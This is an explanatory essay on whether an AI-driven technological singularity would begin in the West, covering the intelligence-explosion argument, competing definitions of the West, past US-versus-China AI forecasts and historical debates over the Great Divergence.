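# Would a technological singularity begin in the West? The case for and against predicting which region leads

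## What does it mean to say that a singularity would begin in the West?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change goes too fast for people to predict or control. Most writers on the subject think it would be caused by an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and the cycle repeats at rising speed. Some of them also predict where it would happen. They usually name the West, which here nearly always means the United States, and the usual rival is China. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about this prediction, because "the West" and "begin in" each have several meanings.

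### The feedback loop

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

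Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described the run-up more concretely, starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably build one with the intelligence of a human baby, and a little more money would get them "the baby Newton". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, he expected giant strides every month in fields such as medicine.

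In the modern version, a developer uses an AI model to do part of its researchers' work, such as writing code and running experiments. This work produces a model that is more capable, or equally capable and cheaper to run. The developer then puts the new model to the same work, running either more copies or fewer, smarter ones, and the next improvement comes sooner than the last.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives figures for this. It estimated that, as of March 2025, the efficiency of running models was growing about tenfold a year and the computing power for running them about 2.5-fold. Together, these rates mean that the number of AI "researchers" of a given ability that the world could run grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. As long as machines contribute little of the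 total research effort, their faster growth barely affects it. If they ever contribute as much as people do, and the trends hold until then, the total starts to grow at roughly the machines' rate. The paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress would probably follow in less than ten years, though this depends heavily on both conditions.

A loop of this kind can also die out. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out when *k* is below one and grows when *k* is above one. In the first pile to go critical, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was only 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If improvements in intelligence take the place of neutrons, there are three broad outcomes. With *k* below one, each improvement leads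 to a smaller one and AI progress fizzles. With *k* slightly above one, AI speeds up economic growth gradually and all over the world. With *k* far above one, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky says that he means this as an illustration and that nothing about uranium shows how minds behave.

The threshold is still useful because it identifies an event that could have a location. We can call the place where the first self-sustaining intelligence explosion occurs its *seat*. A company whose engineers write most of their code with an AI model's help is not a seat unless each round of help leads to another at least as large.

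The current sense of the word "singularity" comes mostly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. John von Neumann had used the term in conversation decades earlier, but Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the idea. He argued that once such intelligence drives progress, the models people use to think about the future stop working, much as an animal's experience would be no guide to human history. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

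He also allowed that it might never come, in which case people would see computer hardware stop improving because nobody had managed to automate the work of designing it. People still dispute whether an intelligence explosion is possible or likely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he also denied that there was any single tipping point, so it is hard to say what event he was dating. Any claim about where the singularity would begin is therefore conditional on an intelligence explosion happening. Someone who gives the explosion itself a one-in-twenty chance can still think the United States by far the likeliest place for it.

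### Which West?

The oldest way to define the West is as a cultural tradition. Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, gave the best-known modern version in *The Clash of Civilizations* (1996). His West descends from western Christendom, Catholic and Protestant, and its features include the rule of law, representative bodies and individualism. It covers western and central Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He excludes Russia and Greece because their tradition is Orthodox, treats Latin America and Japan as separate civilisations, and places Taiwan with China in the "Sinic" civilisation. Japan and Taiwan are both rich democracies under American protection, but Huntington sorted countries by cultural inheritance.

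Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, distrusts definitions of this kind. In the opening of his book, excerpted in WBUR's *Why the West Rules for Now* (2010), he objects that anyone can pick a value to stand for Westernness, countries that exemplify it and a convenient comparison, and so reach a conclusion that flatters them. In *Social Development*, the book's technical companion, Morris (2010) instead defines West and East by their origins. The West is all the societies that developed from one of the places where farming began after the last Ice Age, around the headwaters of the Euphrates and the Tigris. The East is all those that developed from another of these places, between the Yellow River and the Yangzi.

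This definition makes the West very large. It includes England, Russia, Mexico and Australia. In *The Measure of Civilization*, a reviewer for Maclean's remarked that it also includes Turkey, Iraq and Iran, which most Westerners think of as Eastern. Morris places Japan in the East and names it as the East's most developed region, alone in 1900 and alongside eastern China in 2000. His list of leading regions omits Taiwan, though by descent it can only belong to the East. Morris does not always keep to this definition. In *Is the west still the best?*, an article for a general audience, he credits the West with two thirds of the world's wealth by adding up Europe and North America, without Iran or Mesopotamia.

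In a third usage, common in present-day politics, "the West" means the United States and its democratic allies. Writers on AI often use a version of this idea without the word. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across "democratic countries". Such a group would normally include Japan, a democracy with a US defence treaty. Taiwan is harder to classify because it holds free elections, but the United States has not recognised it as a state since 1979 and has no mutual defence treaty with it. Whether Taiwan counts depends on whether the criterion is democracy or alliance, which people who use the term seldom have to specify.

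Most predictions about AI are about American companies, so the sensible default is to define the West narrowly, as Western Europe and the societies settled from it, chiefly the United States. This is close to Huntington's list and excludes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Some arguments for a Western lead implicitly include those three, usually where chip manufacturing is involved, and the wider meaning then needs to be made explicit.

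### Where is an AI project?

Suppose a company based in California trains a model in a data centre in one of the Gulf states. The chips were made in Taiwan, and the researchers were born in a dozen countries. If the model turns out to be good enough at AI research to set off an intelligence explosion, where would the explosion have begun?

If the test is where the developer is based, the singularity began in the United States. This test is about control, because the developer's managers decide whether the loop keeps running, and its home government can most easily inspect, restrict or take over the company.

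If we judge by where the computers are, the singularity began in the Gulf. This test is about who could physically cut the power or seize the machines. But the company could train the model in the Gulf and then run thousands of copies in Oregon, so anyone using this test has to say which computers count. Oregon is the better answer, because the running copies do the research that drives the loop.

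Using the chip factory as the test places the beginning in Taiwan, even though the intelligence explosion would happen elsewhere. Without the factory there would have been no model, or a later and weaker one, so this test shows who could have prevented the singularity. It shows much less about who could stop it once it had begun, because chips that have already shipped keep working.

The birthplaces of the team's members are some evidence of which countries educate good researchers and which ones attract them. They do little to locate the event. If half of the people in a Californian laboratory grew up in China, that is a significant fact about migration, but a singularity that began in the laboratory would still have begun in California.

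Each of these places can then be in or out of "the West", depending on the definition.

| Test | Place | West as cultural tradition (Huntington) | West as line of descent (Morris) | West as allied democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's base | California | in | in | in |
| Data centre | Gulf state | out | in | out |
| Chip factory | Taiwan | out | out | unclear |
| Researchers' birthplaces | many countries | mixed | mixed | mixed |

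The surprising Gulf entry under descent follows from the Gulf's location just downstream of where the West, by that definition, began. More importantly, the three definitions agree only in the top row. If an American developer is judged by where it is based, the dispute over the meaning of the West makes no difference to the answer. That is a good practical reason to use the developer's base as the standard test of the seat, and to name another test whenever an argument depends on one. However, this choice favors the United States by giving it full credit for a machine that it could not have built alone.

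A singularity may also not begin in any one place. Yudkowsky contrasts two extremes. In a local explosion, there are few leading projects, they keep their methods to themselves, and one pulls away after finding an improvement that the others lack. In a global explosion, there are many projects, their systems are similar enough to trade code and ideas freely, and each system gets most of its improvement from the others. The projects explode as a group, although no single one does so alone. He leaned towards the local picture, chiefly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be very large, but he conceded that open-source chess programs had sped each other up by sharing. Vinge listed an even more dispersed possibility, which would be hard to assign to any country. He thought that the Internet, meaning the network and its users together, might bring on the singularity before anything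 else did.

So a prediction that names a region assumes a fairly local explosion, besides assuming an explosion.

### Three claims of different strength

With the terms fixed, "it would begin in the West" can still mean at least three things:

1. Western developers are ahead now.
2. Western developers will be ahead when an intelligence explosion starts.
3. Western developers will be ahead then because of something lasting in Western civilisation.

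People slide between these easily. A typical argument opens with this month's model rankings and ends with the Enlightenment.

The claim that Western developers are ahead now can be checked by comparing test results for each region's best models, on the same tests and at the same date, and by counting computing power and researchers. The measurements can be poor, and developers may keep their best models unreleased, but checking the claim doesn't require a theory of history. The answer may not hold for long, because one new model can change it.

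The claim that the West will be ahead *when a singularity starts* is a forecast, and it needs more support than evidence of who leads today. It requires knowing whether the gap is growing or shrinking, how often early leaders in comparable technologies kept their place, and what might set this leader back, such as a war over Taiwan. Above all, it requires some idea of the date. Today's ranking is strong evidence about who will be ahead if the singularity is a year away, but weak evidence if it is thirty years away, as is almost everything else that people currently measure. The forecast also doesn't strictly depend on a present lead, since a country that is behind today could be ahead by the time a singularity starts.

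Over a century or two, the distinction between "the West" and "the United States" also matters, because the West could keep its lead while the United States lost it. Morris locates the most developed part of the West in France and Britain in 1800, in a group of countries on both sides of the Atlantic in 1900, and in the United States alone in 2000.

The claim about civilisation is causal, so rankings cannot establish it, however long the West stays ahead. Its defenders have to name the cause, such as a kind of institution or an attitude to inquiry, and show that it contributed to earlier Western successes and is contributing to AI now. They also have to show that rivals lack it and cannot easily copy it. This requires comparisons across centuries and societies, including societies that had the supposed cause and did not lead. Defenders must also answer scholars who doubt that it makes sense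 to describe a civilisation as ahead. If an American company did set off an intelligence explosion, the forecast would be correct, but the claim about civilisation would be only slightly better supported, since cheap capital, immigration or luck could also explain the event.

Defining the West by its free institutions and then using those institutions to explain its lead is circular. That definition also lets people count Taiwan as Western whenever their argument depends on its chip factories. To be testable, the claim needs a list of countries that is chosen on other grounds beforehand and not changed afterward.

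## Who has predicted where it would happen, and how have the predictions fared?

Forecasts of where a singularity would begin are hard to find. People have mostly predicted which country will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a person, or which country will lead in AI. Either could be a decent guide to where an intelligence explosion would start, but both kinds of forecast can come true even if the explosion starts in another country.

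### The case for China, 2009 to 2020

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009, partly to check a colleague's glowing reports of research prospects there. He left thinking the colleague was probably right. In *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009), Goertzel argued that China could overtake everyone else if it attracted enough foreign AGI experts.

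Goertzel wrote that China's economy was still growing in a world recession, that skilled labour was cheap, and that the central government could fund a technology heavily and quickly once it decided to. Students knew a lot of mathematics and worked long hours. He also thought that American funders held a grudge against AI, whereas China had never been through an "AI winter", a collapse of funding after failed promises. The disadvantages were that Chinese universities taught in narrow disciplines, people often kept new ideas and criticisms to themselves, and restrictions on travel and websites isolated researchers. China also lacked a large software industry where people could learn to manage complex projects. Goertzel wanted foreigners as much for their experience of running research groups as for their ideas about AGI.

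Much of this list is out of date. The American grudge has gone. The RAND Forecasting Initiative notes that the Trump administration published a plan called "Winning the AI Race" in July 2025. China now has the software industry. Some writers now count China's economy against it. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, for example, Guo and Xu (2026) blame weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation.

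Goertzel predicted that if China failed to take the lead, the reason would be poor recruitment of foreign experts. They don't seem to have come in large numbers, but Chinese developers got close to the frontier anyway. The usual explanation today for why China doesn't lead is a shortage of advanced chips, which aren't on either of Goertzel's lists.

A reporter asked four experts about the geopolitics of AI for Axios' *The war to create the singularity*, published in December 2017, and three named a country. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and the entrepreneur Azeem Azhar said China. Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, said the United States, because it had the best universities, the most innovative private sector and the biggest lead in the most important technologies. He added that groundbreaking AI would probably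 come from combining insights from many fields, which he expected Beijing to find difficult. This is close to Goertzel's complaint about narrow disciplines.

Moore also guessed that the chance of a breakthrough to superhuman intelligence was about 5 percent in any decade. If that rate stays constant, the cumulative chance reaches 50 percent after about 135 years. His answer was therefore largely a guess about China in the twenty-second century, and the lead American models held a few years later doesn't show that it was wrong.

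Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor who had run Google's business in China, made the best-known case for China in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), though his forecast was much more about business than about AGI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Kai-Fu Lee called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into its space programme. China's leaders then set targets for making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lee thought that the big discovery, deep learning, had already happened, and that success would now go to whoever applied it fastest and with the most data.

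In August 2020, Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, drew on Lee's book for the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* They put a date on their forecast, which few others have done. They judged that, on the then-current trajectory, the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, and China would then catch up and quickly pass it.

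Allison and Schmidt drew their evidence mainly from products and people. Chinese consumers spent 50 dollars through mobile payments for every dollar Americans spent that way, and Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a facial-recognition contest. China produced 185,000 computer science graduates a year, against 65,000 in the United States. Nine of the twenty most valuable internet companies were Chinese, up from two five years earlier. Allison and Schmidt thought China would win because of its data if the decade was mostly about implementing known methods, but that the United States would have the advantage if progress depended on new breakthroughs like deep learning, because it could recruit from the whole world.

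The five years ended in August 2025. China has gained, but in a September 2026 headline, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still described it as closing the gap. The first half of the forecast did well, but the overtaking is late at best, at least for the most capable models. Allison and Schmidt were writing about AI in use, though, and someone judging by payments or surveillance cameras could fairly say China was ahead before they published. In hindsight, their weakest claim is that brain power matters more in AI than computing power. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic, an American AI developer, explained the American edge by pointing to chips and computing power, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*.

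### Hazell's 70 percent

Julian Hazell, who writes on AI policy, took the other side in *Is China overhyped as an AI superpower?*, published on 2 February 2023. A day later he posted his conclusions to a forum as *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower* (Hazell, 2023). There he attached a figure of 70 percent to the claim that the United States is "currently much more likely" to create transformative AI before China, especially if it happens within 5 to 15 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the claim is only that the United States is "much more likely" to be first, the figure should not be read as a 70 percent chance that it will be.

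A commenter, MichaelA, pointed out that this gives the likelihood of a likelihood, with a condition about dates mixed in confusingly. Hazell agreed. He had written his conclusions first and then noted how confident he was in each. A person could be 70 percent sure that the United States is the clear favourite while putting its chance of coming first at 65 percent or at 90, so the number can't be compared with a betting price.

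Hazell's main reasons were that China could not make advanced chips, that the American government had just moved to cut off its supply, and that top researchers tended to leave and not return. Allison and Schmidt had reported that four in five Chinese students abroad now went home. Both claims can be true if the best AI researchers are less likely to return than students in general.

Hazell also made a side claim that is easier to check, saying he was 80 percent confident that the gap between the leader and a second-placed China would grow as the technology matured. The gap has since shrunk, and Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, calls it effectively closed. He had also listed what would change his mind, including China closely following the West in the research that matters. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 was an obvious possible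 example.

Another item was a major algorithmic discovery coming out of China. The AI researcher David Krueger replied that this had already happened in 2015, when Kaiming He invented residual networks, whose shortcut connections are now part of the standard design for language models. The example counters the idea that China only copies well, but it is weak evidence that a singularity would begin in China. Kaiming He did the work at Microsoft's research laboratory there, so judging by where the developer is based, the credit goes to an American company.

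### What the forecasting sites have asked

Of the forecasting-platform questions about national leadership found for this report, only one has been resolved. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) appeared on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, and asked whether China would have a developer in the top group. More than 130 forecasters put the chance at 83 percent, and the question resolved yes in May 2024, well ahead of its deadline. The forecasters deserve some credit, since many commentators at the time thought China hardly counted. However, the question did not test which country would lead, because a country can have a frontier laboratory and still come second.

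The closest thing to a forecast of where a singularity would begin is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). In November 2025, 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, 34.6 percent, OpenAI 21.2 percent and Anthropic 18.2 percent. All three are American, so the forecast gave the United States at least 74 percent. By July 2026, the number of forecasters had risen to 98. Another Metaculus question, *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024), stood at 25 percent in October 2025, with a range from 15 to 50 percent. Only 17 people had answered it, ambiguous cases count as yes, and the largest model may not be the best.

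In December 2025, 25 traders in a play-money market on Manifold, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, gave the United States a much lower chance, 39 percent, and gave China 22 percent. Adding Britain, the European Union, Switzerland and Canada brings the West to 52 percent. The market's test is the first country whose economy grows at an annual rate above 30 percent for a quarter because of AI. Traders are therefore betting on which country benefits first, and Singapore, at 6 percent, could pass the test by using models built elsewhere.

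Another market, Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?*, had three traders and stood at 60 percent. That price doesn't show which country they expected to be first, because the market resolves yes if *either* country announces AGI by the end of 2030.

In 2026, two groups of forecasters expected Chinese models to match a level that an American model had already reached, but not to take the lead. In May, a market with 140 traders, listed on the explorer site Struct, gave an 8 percent chance that a Chinese company would hold the top score on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, at any point before the end of the year. That summer, the forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, by March 2027. They chose 160 to represent the level of Claude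 Fable, an American model that was already out. The two forecasts are compatible because matching a level the leader has already reached is much easier than passing the leader. So far, both look right. By July 2026, Chinese models had reached LMArena's top five, according to State of AI, but none had taken and held first place.

### The argument on LessWrong

Members of the discussion site LessWrong often talk about AI risk and about scoring their own predictions. After DeepSeek's success, one of them posted *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a collection of old statements by well-known members and people close to the community. The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy had said there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries at all. Another claim was that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing over AGI. The member who posted the collection argued that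 these errors all underestimated China, that hardly anyone had admitted them, and that people had based their case for pausing Western AI on them.

Many of the replies were hostile, though some made good points. Leahy answered that he had been describing the situation at the time of a podcast two years earlier, and compared himself to someone who says in 2006 that there is no recession and hears it quoted back in 2008. A user named garrison said he had only pointed out that a 793-page report offered no evidence that China was racing to AGI, and had never claimed that it wasn't. Another member thought the main prediction still held, which was that China would not be the first to build a dangerous AGI because it was short of computing power and its government prized stability. On this view, China had followed fast, as everyone had expected.

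The quotations don't justify the word "everyone". The claim that China lacks interest in AGI has proved the least accurate. One reply was that Chinese companies might want useful AI without believing in AGI. But Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that in June 2026 DeepSeek was planning to double its departments to become a driving force in AGI, and that its competitor Zhipu was raising money for the same purpose. These plans don't establish what the Chinese government wants.

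The post's author also overreached in the comments, where he went from saying China had caught up to saying it was in the lead, which the rankings have not shown. He pressed garrison on what evidence would prove him wrong, and garrison suggested a government gathering much of the country's computing power into one national project. The author rejected that definition of "racing", and the discussion stalled.

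### Mistakes that both sides make

People on both sides have tended to pick whatever seemed scarce at the time and assume it would keep deciding which region led. Goertzel picked experienced foreigners; Lee, Allison and Schmidt picked data; and Hazell picked mostly chips. Hazell's choice looks best at present, but it is also the most recent, and he allowed that transformative AI might need less computing power than people thought.

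Forecasters have also been too quick to extrapolate trends. Allison and Schmidt saw China gaining and predicted that it would take the lead. Hazell saw China behind and expected it to fall further back. Neither forecast fits very well with China staying close behind for years without taking the lead.

Some forecasters also had a personal or commercial interest in the outcome. Goertzel said he was thinking of moving to China for part of each year, and Lee's fund invested in Chinese AI companies. The head of the American company Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell the new president that America must win the "AI war", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Anthropic paper argues for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Anthropic's rivals, and forecasts an American lead of one to two years in 2028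 if governments adopt them. These interests don't make the forecasts false, but they are a reason to give more weight to anonymous crowds, which are small but have nothing to sell.

Nobody can yet score forecasts of where a singularity would begin, because there has been no self-sustaining intelligence explosion. Metaculus's question on the first AGI stays open until 2075. Several of the forecasts could also be defended even if the region they predicted did not lead. Goertzel's depends on China recruiting foreigners, and if China never passes the United States, Allison and Schmidt can say that Americans heeded their warning. A first intelligence explosion would also provide only one result, which would do little to show who had judged the odds better. If it happens in California, someone who gave the United States a 60 percent chance and someone who gave it 90 percent will both have favored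 the right country.

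## Does the West's past lead give a reason to expect it to lead again?

The last technological change on anything like this scale, the Industrial Revolution, began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. The simplest historical argument for a Western singularity is that the next one should therefore begin in the same civilisation. For that to follow, four things have to be true:

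1. Britain came first for a reason, and not mostly by luck.
2. The reason applied to the West in general, and not only to eighteenth-century Britain.
3. The West still has this advantage, and its rivals lack it.
4. The same advantage would help to start an intelligence explosion.

Hardly anyone disputes that Britain industrialized first, but historians disagree about why. Their answers depend a lot on how long the West had been ahead. If it had led for thousands of years, the cause is probably deep and durable, but an accident is more plausible if Britain only passed China around 1800. Morris calls these "long-term lock-in" and "short-term accident" theories, and he built an index of social development to test them.

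### Sixteen thousand years in one number

Morris uses "social development" to mean roughly a society's ability to get things done in the world. He insists it has nothing to do with moral worth or happiness. The index has four components: the energy people capture, their organisation (with the size of the largest city as a proxy), their capacity to make war, and their information technology. He scores only the most developed part of each region, so that Russian serfs don't lower the figure for industrial England.

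For each component, the region that did best in the year 2000 gets 250 points, and every other score is in proportion. Americans in 2000 captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, counting food, fuel and raw materials, so the West gets 250 points for energy. The Japanese figure was 104,000, which gives the East about 113. Britain's figure of 38,000 in 1800 is worth about 41. A region that came top in every component in 2000 would have 1,000 points, but the West has fewer because Tokyo was much bigger than New York.

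These are the totals for some of the dates in Morris's tables, with the size of the lead worked out from them:

| Year (CE) | West | East | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3 | 34.2 | West, by 27% |
| 500 | 34.8 | 30.3 | West, by 15% |
| 600 | 29.8 | 35.2 | East, by 18% |
| 1100 | 30.8 | 42.2 | East, by 37% |
| 1500 | 33.4 | 39.2 | East, by 18% |
| 1700 | 41.0 | 45.3 | East, by 11% |
| 1800 | 50.6 | 49.8 | West, by 2% |
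| 1900 | 170.2 | 71.1 | West, by 139% |
| 2000 | 906.4 | 564.8 | West, by 60% |

The two regions start level in 14,000 BCE. The West then leads until 541 CE and the East until 1773, and the West has led since. Morris thinks this pattern refutes both the theory that the West was always bound to dominate and the theory that its dominance is a recent accident, because the East led for 1,200 years and the West led for most of the time before 1773.

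Morris's own explanation is geography, whose effects change as societies develop. He argues that farming began in the West because the plants and animals easiest to domesticate lived there. The East took the lead after migrants turned the wet valleys of southern China into rice-farming land. Western Europe was a backwater until sailors could cross oceans, when it gained an advantage from being about half as far from the Americas as China was. The Atlantic trade that followed gave Europeans the reasons and the means to develop science and then to mechanise production.

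Morris expected objections to the index. He answers the complaint that scoring societies dehumanises people by saying that "why does the West rule?" is a comparative question, so anyone who wants an answer has to compare. He invites critics who think he is measuring the wrong thing to propose something better. He tells those who prefer other components that most of them moved together for most of history, so energy alone gives nearly the same picture, including the Eastern lead. He keeps the others because they diverged in the twentieth century, when energy capture per person roughly doubled while war-making capacity rose fifty-fold.

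The remaining objection is that Morris's scores are wrong. He agrees that they must be, and tests how wrong they can be before his argument fails. When he raises every Western score by 10 percent and lowers every Eastern score by 10 percent, the East still leads for seven centuries. When he does the reverse, the West still leads for 56 percent of the period. Errors of 20 percent would refute his argument, but he thinks they are too large to believe, because they would put ancient Rome within five points of industrial Japan in 1900.

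This is a decent defence of the broad pattern, though not of the exact dates. A Western lead of 2 percent in 1800 is well inside the margin of error he accepts, so the index can't reliably show who was ahead when the Industrial Revolution began. A reviewer in the Australian magazine Quadrant warned more generally that one author covering so many fields risks making errors, but added that specialists who stay in their own fields never see the big picture.

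The weighting is a bigger problem. In a review of *The Measure of Civilization*, the later book on the index, Jones noted that energy capture counts for most in the combined score. That understates its weight before 1800, since energy makes up 85 percent of the Western total in 1700. By 2000 its share has dropped to 28 percent, and war-making, for which the West has 250 points and the East 12.5, accounts for about 70 percent of the gap between the regions. The index is therefore close to a measure of energy use for most of the period it covers, but by 2000 it is largely a measure of American weapons.

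### When does the East overtake?

Morris also projected the scores forward. In *Ian Morris's Big Idea* (The Daily Beast, 2013), he said that if both regions keep developing at their twentieth-century pace, the East will catch up in 2103, when each will have about 5,000 points. He called this pace a highly conservative assumption and said the prediction was highly unlikely to come true. He meant it to make people think about what might happen.

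The sum is easy to check. Between 1900 and 2000, the Western score grew 5.3-fold and the Eastern score 7.9-fold, which is about 1.7 percent a year against 2.1 percent. Over a century, the East therefore gains on the West by a factor of about 1.49. In 2000 the West was ahead by a factor of 1.60. The number of years the East needs is

100 × ln(1.60) ÷ ln(1.49) ≈ 118,

so the published totals put the crossing in 2118, about fifteen years later than Morris's date. In 2103 itself, the West would still be ahead by roughly 5,070 points to 4,780.

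Fifteen years hardly matter, because small changes in the assumptions move the date much further. All the dates below come from the same totals:

| Assumption | Year the East overtakes |
|---|---|
| Both regions grow at their 1900–2000 rates | 2118 |
| Eastern growth is 0.1 percentage points a year higher | about 2095 |
| Eastern growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower | about 2157 |
| True Western scores are 10% lower and Eastern ones 10% higher | 2068 |
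| True Western scores are 10% higher and Eastern ones 10% lower | 2168 |
| War-making is left out of the index | 2025 |
| Each region gains the same number of points per century as in 1900–2000 | never |

Morris's scores could be off by 10 percent without changing his account of the past, but errors of that size spread the date when the East overtakes the West across a century. Leaving weapons out of the scores brings that date forward to last year. If the scores rise by a fixed number of points rather than a fixed percentage, the gap keeps widening, because the West gained 736 points in the twentieth century and the East 494.

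Morris has also suggested that the East could catch up with the West in 2050 if change keeps accelerating. On his totals, the East's advantage in annual growth would have to rise from 0.4 percentage points to almost one. This is possible, but nothing in the index makes it likely.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion before 2040 could still take the projection as mild support for the West, since most versions put the West ahead until then. But it is a poor guide to a contest between the United States and China, because the East's energy score for 2000 is Japan's and its organisation score is based on the size of Tokyo.

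Morris doesn't think the date of overtaking matters most. According to Quadrant's reviewer, Morris considers two very different futures, "the Singularity" and "Nightfall". In the Singularity, as described by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, people merge with their machines. Nightfall is named after an Isaac Asimov story about a civilisation that collapses when darkness falls.

A score of 5,000 would mean gaining more than four times as many points in one century as in the previous sixteen thousand years. Morris doubts that "East" and "West" would still describe much after so much change. He thinks fast transport and shared dangers are already making geography less meaningful, and he suggests that by the time the West has lost its lead, it may no longer matter which region is ahead.

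The other future worries him because development has reversed before. He told The Daily Beast that the same five forces were present at each great collapse: uncontrolled migration, epidemics, state failure, famine and climate change. In 2013 he thought that a warming climate wouldn't destroy humanity by itself, but that hungry migrants could topple governments and set off nuclear wars. After such a collapse, neither region would have much left to lead.

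He may well be right that the choice between these futures matters more than the ranking. But his claim is about the world after a singularity, so it leaves open where the first machines would be built.

### Coal and colonies

Like Morris, Joseph Needham thought that China was ahead for a long time. Needham, a British biochemist who became the leading Western historian of Chinese science, spent decades cataloguing Chinese inventions. In *The Grand Titration* (1969), he asked why modern science developed in Europe and not in China, given that for about fifteen centuries the Chinese had been better than Europeans at putting knowledge of nature to practical use. Scholars call this the Needham question. People usually quote only the first half, which makes it sound like a question about Chinese failure.

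Nathan Sivin, another historian of Chinese science, thought it was a bad question. He compared it to asking why your name isn't on page three of today's newspaper. There is rarely a specific explanation for why something didn't happen, and people who seek one tend to treat Europe's path as normal and look for what stopped China from following it.

Kenneth Pomeranz, an American historian of China, reversed the question in *The Great Divergence* (2000) by asking why England didn't become the Yangtze delta. His title is now the standard name for the large gap in wealth and power that opened between Western Europe and the rest of Eurasia. He belongs to the California School, a loose group named for the state where many of its members taught, which also includes R. Bin Wong and Andre Gunder Frank. They hold that the most advanced parts of China and Europe were economically comparable until the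 late eighteenth century.

Pomeranz objected to the usual comparison between England and the whole of China, because China was as large and varied as Europe. He instead compared England with the Yangtze delta, a rich region around modern Shanghai with more than thirty million people. He argued that the two had similar life expectancy and consumption, and that the delta's markets in land and labour were, if anything, freer than those of western Europe.

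He also thought both regions were running short of land, which supplied their food, cloth, fuel and timber. Without relief, each would have had to put ever more labour into every acre. England got relief from two sources.

The first was coal, which was plentiful in England close to towns and waterways, whereas China's big deposits were in the north-west, far from the delta. English mines also tended to flood, so their owners needed pumps. The earliest steam engines wasted so much fuel that they made little sense except at a pithead, where coal cost almost nothing. Using them there gave engineers a chance to improve them. China's north-western mines were dry and prone to fire, so miners needed ventilation rather than pumps.

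England also got relief from the Americas, where enslaved people grew sugar and cotton on land that Britain didn't have. Pomeranz calculated that by 1830, replacing Britain's American cotton with home-grown wool would have taken more than 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's cropland and pasture put together.

If he is right, the historical argument for a Western singularity is weak. Britain would have come first because of where the coal lay and which continent was nearest, and most of the West didn't share those advantages.

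Much of the later research contradicts Pomeranz, at least on dates. Robert Allen and colleagues (2011), in *Wages, Prices, and Living Standards in China, 1738–1925*, compared how much unskilled workers' wages could buy. In the eighteenth century, labourers in Beijing, Canton and the cities of the delta lived about as well as those in the poorer parts of Europe, such as Milan, and far worse than those in London or Amsterdam. Defenders of Pomeranz reply that few Chinese lived on wages, so a city labourer may have been much poorer than a typical farming family.

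That reply doesn't rebut estimates of total income. In *Before the Great Divergence?*, Bozhong Li and Jan Luiten van Zanden (2012) found that income per person in the Netherlands in the 1820s was almost twice that of a district in the delta. Farmers in the two places were about equally productive, so the gap was in industry and services. Li is usually counted as a member of the California School, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

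*China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li, 2018) estimates that China had the world's highest living standards around the eleventh century and had fallen behind Italy by 1300. The delta may have kept up with the richest parts of Europe for some time after that, but by 1750 China was so far behind that even its richest region could not have matched them. Pomeranz has since moved his own date for the divergence back to between 1700 and 1750.

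His explanation has critics too. Gregory Clark and David Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution*, concluded from coal rents and prices that owning the coalfields added almost nothing to English incomes. Coal and colonies also can't have been enough by themselves, since Spain had an empire and the southern Netherlands (now Belgium) had coal, but neither industrialised first.

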